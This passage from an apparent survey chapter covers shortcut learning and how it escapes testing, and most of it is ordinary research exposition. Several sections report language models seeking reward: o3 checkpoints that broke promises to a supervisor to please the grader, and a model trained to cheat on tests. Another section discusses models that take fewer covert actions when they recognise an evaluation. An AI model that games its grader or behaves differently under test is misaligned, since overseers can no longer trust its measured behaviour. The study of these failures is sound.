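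Another version replaced the labels with years. The model started as a mixture of characters that each answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Training on questions labelled 2025 shifted the model to the character with the 2025 cutoff, and further training on 2026 questions shifted it to the one with the 2026 cutoff. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. Developers who keep retraining a model on its most recent tasks could similarly fix each failure only after it appears.

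### Models that side with their grader

During training, an automatic grader scores a language model's outputs. If the grader rewards what the developers want, the goals of doing what the developers want and doing what the grader rewards produce the same behaviour, just as the goals of reaching the coin and moving right did. A model that has learned about its own training can learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

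Højmark and colleagues used training to change a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards, because a capable model that is simply told this may recognise the statement as a test. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which OpenAI's leadership values honesty while the grader rewards finishing the task, and another on documents that reversed the two. They then gave both copies a coding task that the copies could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

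The models were checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OpenAI's o3. They came from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. These are the shares of cases in which each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

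The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it was given any documents as after it was given the ones about completion, so those documents did not make it less honest. The documents about honesty made it keep its promise. In the early checkpoint, both sets reduced promise-breaking, and the researchers suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general. The difference between the copies is therefore a better measure of reward-seeking than either copy's rate of promise-breaking alone.

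Tests with harmless coding habits gave a similar result. The researchers instilled beliefs about who preferred which style, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 evaluations. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. None of these figures apply to the o3 model OpenAI released, which had further training.

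Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Reward-seeking may be harder to remove than an ordinary shortcut. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels helped because an agent that only moved right then earned less reward. A reward-seeking model can also work out what the grader rewards in the new examples and earn full reward on them.

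More varied training may even encourage models to reason about how to satisfy the grader. A habit that works in only one environment is reinforced only when the model trains there, whereas reasoning about the grader can earn reward in every environment. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, presents a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking reasoning dominates by the end of training if the environments are varied enough, however rare it was at the start. If real training works the same way, variety would protect against narrow goals such as moving right but promote the broader unintended goal of seeking reward. The o3 experiment did not test this prediction, because it did not vary the number of environments.

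### The counting argument

Some AI safety researchers argue that an unintended goal is the likely result of training as well as a possible one. Their reasoning, known as the counting argument, can be set out in four steps:

1. Many different goals would lead an agent to behave well throughout its training.
2. Its designers intended very few of them.
3. Training does not favour the intended goals enough to make up for their small number.
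4. The agent will therefore probably learn an unintended goal.

People often leave out the claim about what training favours, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

The claim that many goals can fit the same training feedback has strong support. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that answers questions about the weather, including some that its developers cannot check. It could learn to report what it believes, or to give the answers that its evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both policies earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method can guarantee the honest policy if its feedback depends only on behaviour. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so training might still produce an honest agent nearly every time.

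It is harder to say what share of the goals that fit the training levels are unintended, because the answer depends on how one counts them. If one counts only "reach the coin" and "move right", half are unintended. But "move right until 2030" and "move right unless the sky is green" also fit, and one could invent more. The intended goal also has endless variants that are technically unintended but harmless, because they differ from it only in situations that will never arise.

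The number of candidate goals matters less than how likely training is to produce each one. Suppose that 1,000 goals are consistent with an agent's training and only one is intended. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of getting the intended goal is 0.1%. If training is 10,000 times as likely to produce the intended goal as any particular alternative, the chance is 91%.

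Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They point out that the same style of argument would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Almost all the functions that fit a network's training examples give wrong answers on new ones, so if training picked among these functions with equal probability, the network would nearly always overfit. Real networks usually do well on new examples, so training does not pick functions this way, and Belrose and Pope see no reason to think that it picks goals this way.

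Evan Hubinger, a researcher whose version of the argument they criticised, replied that they should have counted the ways a network could implement each function, rather than the functions themselves. Simple functions have many more implementations than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. The question about goals then becomes whether the intended goal is simpler than its rivals. In CoinRun it probably was not, because an agent can move right without recognising a coin.

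The comparison with overfitting also has a limit. Networks do well on new examples of the same kind as their training data, and the CoinRun agents likewise handled new levels easily as long as the coin was at the end. This shows that training avoids useless rules, but not that it is more likely to produce the intended rule than a shortcut that works equally well on the same levels.

The maze experiments support Belrose and Pope's claim that training favours some goals over others. If all goals were equally likely, Brown and Young could not have predicted their agents' preferences from the agents' training histories. But training can favour the wrong goal, as it did when Langosco and colleagues' agents ran past the coin across different random seeds.

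Reinforcement learning can also amplify whatever preference a model starts with. Barzdukas and colleagues prove this for an idealised model that mixes several fixed policies and learns only how often to use each. Policies that earn less than the maximum reward disappear. Among those that earn the maximum, any initial difference in frequency keeps growing. Suppose two such policies start at 20% and 10%, and the remaining 70% of behaviour earns nothing. By the time 93% of behaviour earns the reward, the first policy accounts for about 79% and the second for about 14%, even though both earn the same reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates similar "rich-get-richer" behaviour.

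The goal a language model is likely to learn may therefore depend heavily on what it tends to do before reinforcement learning begins. Training on human writing and then on examples of helpful behaviour could make the intended goal much more likely from the start, which the counting argument ignores. The o3 checkpoints are a reason not to rely on this effect, because they became more likely to side with the grader as reinforcement learning continued.

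## Why tests before deployment miss the dependency

The CoinRun agents did well on every new level with the coin at the end, and nobody could see that they were ignoring the coin until the researchers moved it. Before releasing a system, developers can look for such a dependency by enlarging the ordinary test, building stress tests, inspecting the model with explanation tools or searching for shortcuts automatically. After release, they can monitor the system's inputs.

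### What a larger test adds

D'Amour and colleagues compare an in-distribution test to a contract. The test guarantees a model's average performance on future data from the same source, but it doesn't guarantee which features the model uses.

If two models give different answers on a share δ of the inputs from that source, their error rates on inputs from that source can differ by at most δ. If δ is zero, no test drawn from that source can distinguish the models, however large the test is.

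If the source contains a few inputs on which the models disagree, a larger test can separate them, but the difference in accuracy stays small. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 shows a cow away from grass, and a model using shape gets it right while a model using grass gets it wrong. In 6,000 test photographs, the models would disagree about six times, always in favour of the shape model. If the models were equally accurate, six disagreements would all favour the same model only about 3% of the time, so the difference is probably real. But most developers would ignore a difference of 0.1 percentage points, even though the grass model misses every cow on a beach.

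In-distribution data may contain more information than the test score captures. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) examined the features that image networks compute just before their final decision. The images of each class form a cloud of points in this feature space. Networks with nearly identical test accuracy could have differently shaped clouds, and when the clouds had fewer effective dimensions, the features were less useful for classifying new kinds of object. The researchers also compared two published versions of each of 20 network designs. Cloud shape predicted which version would transfer better, and did so more reliably than accuracy. These experiments tested transfer to new classes rather than a broken shortcut, so it is unclear whether the same measurements would detect reliance on grass.

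### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test:

- A stratified test divides an ordinary test set by some attribute, such as skin type, and compares the scores of the groups.
- A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Developers can alter existing images, for example by pixelating them, or collect new ones with a different camera.
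- A contrastive test changes one input at a time in a way that should not affect the right answer, and checks whether the model's answer changes.

A contrastive test can reveal errors that don't change average accuracy. Suppose that replacing the backgrounds of 1,000 photographs makes 80 right answers wrong and 80 wrong answers right. A shifted test would find no change in accuracy, but a contrastive test would show that the background changed 160 answers.

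Stratified and contrastive tests work only if somebody has already thought of the feature. To compare patients with and without chest drains, a hospital needs a record of who had one. Developers cannot make up for not knowing the feature by testing every possible group, because ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, and a test set of 10,000 images averages about ten per group. A contrastive test also needs a way to change the suspect feature and nothing else. It is easy to swap the side marker on an X-ray but hard to change the patient's posture.

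A test on shifted data can reveal reliance on a feature that nobody suspected, if that feature differs in the new data. Testing at another hospital might reveal reliance on a metal token, but it would not reveal reliance on chest drains, which other hospitals also use. Developers have to suspect a particular shortcut before they can choose a shift that breaks it. Retraining with different random seeds can show that models vary on a stress test, but developers need to have the stress test first.

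Developers also have to measure the right behaviour. A test that checked only the agents' answers could have missed their needless web searches, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

A model that passes one stress test can still fail another, so D'Amour and colleagues suggest developing good practice for designing tests for each application, rather than agreeing on a standard set. A model that predicts medical risk may need to work in later years, for other groups of patients or under different hospital routines, depending on where doctors will use it.

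### Accuracy on the line

Some evidence suggests that ordinary test scores are a better guide than these examples imply. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models on familiar data and on new data for the same task. Models that did better on the familiar data usually did better on the new data too, and the relationship was often very precise.

The researchers first converted each accuracy with the function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which spreads out accuracies close to 100%. In many comparisons, the converted accuracies then lay close to a straight line:

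Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

The line explained 99.7% of the variation for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

This pattern is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't mean that the chosen model will work well. If a is 1 and b is −1, a model with 97.7% accuracy on familiar data has 84.1% on new data, and a model with 84.1% on familiar data has 50% on new data. The first model is still more accurate, but its error rate has risen from 2.3% to 15.9%. All the models could also share a shortcut and still lie on the line.

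Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models try to detect breast cancer that has spread, was one exception. The images come from several hospitals. Miller and colleagues found that among models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained after they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

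Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that in the same tissue data, accuracy at the new hospital could even fall as accuracy at the familiar ones rose. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained the last layer of each, varying the seed and the number of passes through the data. Accuracy tended to follow this pattern among the retrained versions of nearly every network. The differences between these versions were small, so the researchers also trained models with a penalty that encouraged them to use different features, and the decline was then obvious.

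Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this decline because of the models they compared. When Teney's team kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the decline was no longer visible. The team found inverse relationships of varying strength in four of five other datasets. In such cases, a developer who stops training when the ordinary score is highest may choose a worse model for the new setting.

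### Images on which better models do worse

A positive relationship across a whole dataset can also hide a negative one in a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for such parts. It has six steps:

1. Train many different models on the familiar data and measure each model's accuracy on held-out examples from the same source.
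2. Run every model on every labelled example in the new data, and record whether its answer is right.
3. Choose how many of the new examples to select, S.
4. Give each new example a weight between 0 and 1, and calculate each model's accuracy on the weighted examples.
5. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between accuracy on the familiar data and accuracy on the weighted examples as low as possible.
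6. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in choosing the weights.

Step 5 minimises the quantity

correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

where λ controls how strongly the method keeps the total weight close to S.

The clearest result came from 1,800 models that decided whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The models were trained on four public collections and tested on 71,433 images from another institution. Across all the new images, accuracy correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on the public collections. On a selected 55,000 of them (77%), the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on the public collections tended to be less accurate on these images.

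These two results are compatible because the remaining images can produce a strong positive relationship. In this invented example, three models classify 100 new X-rays:

| | Accuracy on old data | Right among 77 selected images | Right among the other 23 | Accuracy on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60 | 5 | 65% |
| Model B | 85% | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Model C | 90% | 56 | 19 | 75% |

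A hospital would choose model C, although it is slightly worse than the other two for most patients. A correlation gives the direction of a relationship but not its size, so the −0.60 does not show how many more patients a better model would misdiagnose.

Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, who says the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The range is this wide because the size of the selected part varied between datasets. But a correlation of −0.60 shows only that better models tended to do worse on those images, not that the best model was the worst of all 1,800.

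### Could the selection have created the result?

OODSelect looks for a negative correlation, so it might find one in accidental errors. The main protection against this is step 6. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using 60% of the models, tuned the method on another 20% and reported results for the remaining 20%. If the selection had relied on accidental errors by the first group of models, the correlation should have disappeared in the last group.

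They also compared the selected images with random ones and with those that the most models got wrong. These are the correlations for chest X-rays:

| Number of images | Selected by OODSelect | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | −0.98 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The figure for 55,000 images comes from repeated resampling and has a standard error of 0.14, so it is consistent with the −0.60 in the main result. The researchers write that the hardest images rarely reverse the relationship, but the correlation for the hardest 7,500 is clearly negative. Difficulty may therefore explain part of the effect in small selections, but not the effect at 55,000, where the hardest images have a strong positive correlation.

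Another possibility is that the better models called more of the new X-rays abnormal. They would then make more mistakes on normal images, and OODSelect would select mainly those. If it had selected every normal image, normal images would have made up about 49% of the 55,000 it selected. If the better models had instead called more images normal, that share could have fallen to about 19%. The actual share was 39%, almost the same as the 38% in the full collection, so neither explanation fits.

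The correlation was weaker but still negative when the researchers chose the images using some families of networks and tested the selection on others. The method did not find large selections in every dataset. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest selection with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the new images.

These checks make it unlikely that chance or selection alone produced the chest X-ray result, but they do not prove that a shortcut caused it. For example, the collections follow different labelling guidelines, so a model that had learned the old guidelines more exactly might make more mistakes under the new ones. The selected images are also hard to describe as a medical group. A category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of them, compared with 61% of all the new images. OODSelect also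 needs the right answers for the new images, so a hospital that has not labelled any of its own cannot use it as a warning.

### What explanation tools reveal

An explanation tool might reveal a shortcut without labelled data from a new hospital. A saliency map exposed the insect classifier's reliance on bubbles because a person could see the bubbles and recognise that they were irrelevant. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such tools also work when the user does not know what to look for.

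The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they marked one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and trained models on the altered images. To check that a model used the mark, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes and measured the share that moved to the marked class. They called a model dependent if this share was above 85%, and normal if it was below 10% for every mark and class.

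The researchers then tested three kinds of tool. Attribution maps, such as saliency maps, score each pixel by its importance to the answer. Concept tools measure how much the answer depends on a concept the user chooses. Training-point rankings list the training images that most influenced an answer.

Attribution maps could highlight the hospital tag when the test image contained it. On hand X-rays, maps from models that depended on the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from normal models scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model uses it. The maps were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

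A developer who doesn't know about the tag may inspect only images without it. On untagged hand X-rays, three of the four attribution methods produced only weakly similar maps for dependent and normal models (similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39). So the dependency had changed the maps somewhat, but a developer with a single model has no normal version to compare it with. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, the concept tool gave statistically indistinguishable results for dependent and normal models.

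Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some of them about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings for a model that depended on one:

| Tool | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
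| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| Concept tool | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |

The tools made people more cautious, but only those who knew about the signals and used the concept tool rejected the model. People who saw training-point rankings also gave a normal model a median rating of 3, so caution did not always mean that people had noticed the fault.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different tools detect unknown spurious correlations, and argues that some of these tools may be effective.

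### Searching for shortcuts automatically

A computer can check many more possible shortcuts than a person can. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests patterns that might act as shortcuts, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The system keeps a pattern only if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

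An association between a pattern and a label in the data does not show that a classifier uses the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore have GPT-4o rewrite texts to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. They use code to confirm that the pattern is gone and a second language model to check the meaning. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label then falls far enough, the system counts the pattern as a shortcut. In a check of 100 rewritten texts, 94 kept the same right answer.

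The search selected ten patterns in MultiNLI, including the overlapping words and negations that earlier researchers had found by hand. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a related model with more pretraining, used six. Neither model used the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten. The verification step is necessary because a strong association in the data may have no effect on a model.

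As a control, the researchers applied the search to film reviews. It found words strongly associated with positive or negative labels, but the edits confirmed none of them as shortcuts. This is the right result, because such words are legitimate evidence of what a reviewer thinks.

Human annotators had recorded mentions of eight identity groups in CivilComments, the collection of online comments. The search had no access to these records but found patterns for all of the groups except "male" and "female". A simpler search for individual words associated with the labels returned only insults and found none of the eight groups.

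UNMASK can find only shortcuts that can be written as a short piece of code, so it misses others, such as a general style of writing. When the researchers ran it on data for testing reward models, it found no patterns in one of the six categories. They could not tell whether that category had no shortcuts or had shortcuts that their code could not describe. Removing a pattern from a text can also change other things about the text, so the measured effect may be larger than the pattern's own effect.

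*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method of searching for unintended objectives in the rewards used to train language models. Obj-Disco compares a model's answers at successive checkpoints. Another language model describes a trend in the answers, such as becoming more concise, and the method calculates how much of the reward the trend explains. It then looks for further trends in the answers whose reward is least explained so far.

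In tests on popular open reward models, the objectives Obj-Disco found accounted for more than 90% of the reward's behaviour. In a safety case study, it found that training had made a model more willing to discuss illegal acts, a change other methods rarely detected. Nobody has to name the objective beforehand, but a language model must be able to describe and score it. The method can also miss behaviour that appears only on prompts outside the dataset. The unexplained part of the reward might be noise or might include a rare but important objective.

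### Monitoring for unfamiliar inputs

If tests cannot cover every condition, developers can monitor the system in use and send unfamiliar inputs to a person. This helps when the model's errors occur on unfamiliar inputs. But a photo of a dog in a meadow can look much like the training photos, and a model that relies on grass may confidently label it "cow".

Salaudeen and colleagues compared OODSelect with a method that used a separate pretrained network to select the new images least similar to the training images. Models that were more accurate on data like the training data were often more accurate on these images too. The method consistently failed to find the negative correlations that OODSelect had found, so dissimilarity to the training images alone does not explain them.

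Other monitors try to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels. One of them, average thresholded confidence, starts with labelled examples of familiar data. If the model gets 90% of these examples right, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of the model's answers to them exceed. The estimated accuracy on the new data is the share of answers there above that level.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods with 1,444 models on 29 datasets. They measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7. These are some of the results:

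| New data | Correlation for thresholded confidence | Effective methods, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with artificial damage | 0.95 | 9 |
| NICO++, objects in new surroundings | 0.97 | 9 |
| Waterbirds, water birds on land | 0.22 | 1 |
| Celebrities, blond men | 0.39 | 0 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, women who are ill | 0.05 | 1 |

The last three rows show groups for which a spurious correlation gives the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that models are overconfident about such groups. For example, a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women may classify a blond man as not blond with high confidence, and a method based on confidence will count that answer as probably right.

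The small size of these groups is probably not the main reason for the failure. The researchers also split another dataset by object type, which did not create a strong spurious correlation, and tried five of the methods on each type. The average correlation across the five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79 for every type. The problem may be even harder to notice in practice, because the data a monitor receives would include only a few blond men among many other people.

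### A sepsis warning that may have followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic, an American company that supplies hospital records software, developed a model that uses those records to warn staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outside researchers had published a large evaluation.

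*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold tested, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising an alert for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

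A score that rises before a patient meets the formal definition of sepsis can still be too late to help. Doctors who suspect sepsis may already have taken blood for testing or started antibiotics, and the model uses records of these actions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays at the same university. The AUC was 0.62 when they included every prediction made before patients met the definition. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded predictions made after staff had begun to test for or treat sepsis.

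One would expect this if the score mostly followed the doctors' own suspicion. But patients are also likely to be sicker, with clearer symptoms, by the time a doctor acts, so the excluded predictions may have been easier for that reason. A contrastive test would separate these explanations by removing the doctors' orders from the model's input while leaving the patient's measurements unchanged. D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar test on their kidney model by removing blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis.

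Evaluating the model at more hospitals might not have exposed the problem, because doctors everywhere order medical tests when they are worried. The evaluation needed to consider when each prediction would be useful. Both studies come from the same university and concern the original model, which Epic has since revised.

### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A language model may detect that it is being tested from signs such as an implausible scenario, an invented company name or a question in the style of a known benchmark. Its behaviour can then depend on those signs, just as an image model's answer can depend on grass.

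Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5% of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, its developers will measure a failure rate of 0.5%. Running more of the same tests would make that figure more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 5%.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, which is evidence that their behaviour depends on whether they think they are being tested.

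Tests can miss the dependency even when the model does not intend to deceive anyone. If developers train a model to behave well in artificial scenarios, it earns the same reward whether it learns to behave well in general or only in artificial scenarios, so training may produce either.

Developers can train a classifier to tell the tests from real requests. If the classifier succeeds, the language model may also be able to tell them apart. Developers then have to work out which artificial details in the tests the model recognises. Once they have, they can give it the same task with and without those details and compare what it does.

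## What extra information removes a shortcut

A stress test can reveal a shortcut, but developers still have to train a model that does not use it. To do that, they need information that separates the shortcut from the intended rule, rather than more data of the same kind. This could be a record of which photographs show grass, or a correctly labeled photograph of a cow on a beach. Somebody has to supply this information, and the effort required varies widely.

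### Labels for groups

Suppose 95 of 100 cow photographs show grass and five show a beach. A model that recognises every cow on grass and misses every cow on a beach has an average error of 5%, but its error on the beach photographs is 100%. A second model that gets 6% of each group wrong has a higher average error, so a comparison based on average error ranks the first model higher.

Group-robust training changes the objective so that the second model wins. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and suspected spurious feature. They then minimised the loss of the worst group:

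max over groups g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | group g]

If the loss is the error rate, this objective is 100% for the first model and 6% for the second. During training, the procedure gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss.

With ordinary settings, the new objective helped on only one of three datasets. A large network can fit every training example, including the exceptions, so the loss approaches zero in every group and the worst-group objective has almost nothing left to improve. In Waterbirds, the smallest group had only 56 of the 4,795 training images, few enough to memorise. The researchers therefore stopped training early, before the network could fit everything. These are the accuracies on the worst group in the test data:

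| | Ordinary, full training | Group-robust, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group-robust, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Celebrities | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Comparing the last two columns exaggerates the gain, because ordinary training did better on the two image datasets when it ran to the end. If we compare each method's best result, the gain is 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on the celebrity photographs and 12 on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by one to four points.

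The main drawback is that every training example needs a group label, which means 162,770 labels for the celebrity photographs. Somebody also has to suspect the feature before labelling starts, and the method doesn't protect against a feature that nobody labelled.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features computed by the earlier layers into an answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that a network relying on a shortcut has often learned the intended feature too, but its last layer gives that feature too little weight. They trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. It scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

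Their remedy has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set of held-out examples that contains equal numbers from every group.

The new layer is a simple linear classifier, and training it takes minutes on one graphics processor. The results were close to those of group-robust training:

| | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, last layer retrained | Worst group, group-robust | Average, ordinary | Average, last layer retrained |
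|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Celebrities | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Only the held-out set needs group labels. For Waterbirds that is about 1,200 images, a quarter of the number in the training set.

The method assumes that the earlier layers have kept the intended feature separate from the shortcut. The assumption held in most experiments, even some in which the shortcut had been perfectly reliable in training. It failed when a simple digit perfectly predicted whether the photograph below it showed a car or a truck. Retraining also had a limited effect on the preference for texture over shape, raising the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained from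 the start on repainted images.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the harmless lesions in the training data had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the cancers did. Retraining raised accuracy on cancers without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some of the units that the new layer relied on responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and changing the last layer's weights cannot separate two features that share a unit.

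The balanced set may also have introduced a new shortcut. Because no real cancer had a patch, the researchers pasted patches into 60 images of cancers to fill the missing group. The retrained model did best on the two groups with patches, scoring 98.6% on cancers and 95.8% on harmless lesions. We would expect this if the model had learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, but the researchers did not test for that.

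If the last layers have lost the intended feature, earlier layers may still contain it. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) trained a new classifier on features selected from every layer, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### Data from several environments

Developers may know where their data came from without knowing which feature is spurious. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses this information by treating each source, such as a hospital, a country or a year, as a separate environment. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, while the link between cows and their shape should stay the same. Developers usually shuffle data from different sources together before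 training, which destroys this evidence.

A model trained to minimise its error in the worst training environment can still rely on a shortcut. In a task with coloured digits, for example, the digit's shape indicates the right label 75% of the time in both training environments, while its colour indicates the right label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. A model that uses only colour therefore does better than one that uses only shape, even in its worse training environment. But in the test environment, colour indicates the right label only 10% of the time.

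Invariant risk minimisation requires something stricter. It divides the model into a part Φ that computes features and a classifier w that turns them into an answer, and then solves

minimise Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over all environments e, such that w is the best possible classifier on Φ in every environment

where Rₑ is the expected error in environment e. With the logistic loss, the best weight on a feature coded as +1 or −1 is proportional to its log-odds of being right. For colour, the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first environment and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, so no single weight is best in both. For shape, they are ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both. Colour therefore breaks the condition and shape satisfies it.

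This problem is too hard to solve directly for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues minimise an approximation:

Σ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

Here Φ is the whole model and w is a number that multiplies its output. If the slope is not zero, the model could lower its error in that environment by becoming more or less confident. λ sets how heavily the objective penalises a nonzero slope.

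Ordinary training on the coloured digits gave an accuracy of 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. Invariant risk minimisation gave 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A network that saw only grey digits reached 73.0% in the test environment, so the method recovered most of the accuracy possible without colour. It also lowered training accuracy by almost 17 percentage points, as expected, because the highest training accuracy requires using colour.

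Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed how many environments the method needs. They assumed unlimited data from each environment and features that combine linearly. The method then finds the intended predictor if there are more environments than features that vary between them. Otherwise it relies on features that vary. The coloured digits had two environments and one varying feature, so they met the condition for finding the intended predictor. If X-rays vary between hospitals in ten ways, developers would need data from at least eleven hospitals.

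Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a worse result without the linear assumption. A model can nearly minimise the practical objective and behave almost exactly like the intended one in training, but go back to using the varying features when a new environment is different enough. If the correlation is reversed in that environment, the model's accuracy is close to zero. The proof does not show that training will find such a model. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that several predictors can satisfy the condition, and the one that does best in the training environments may do worse elsewhere.

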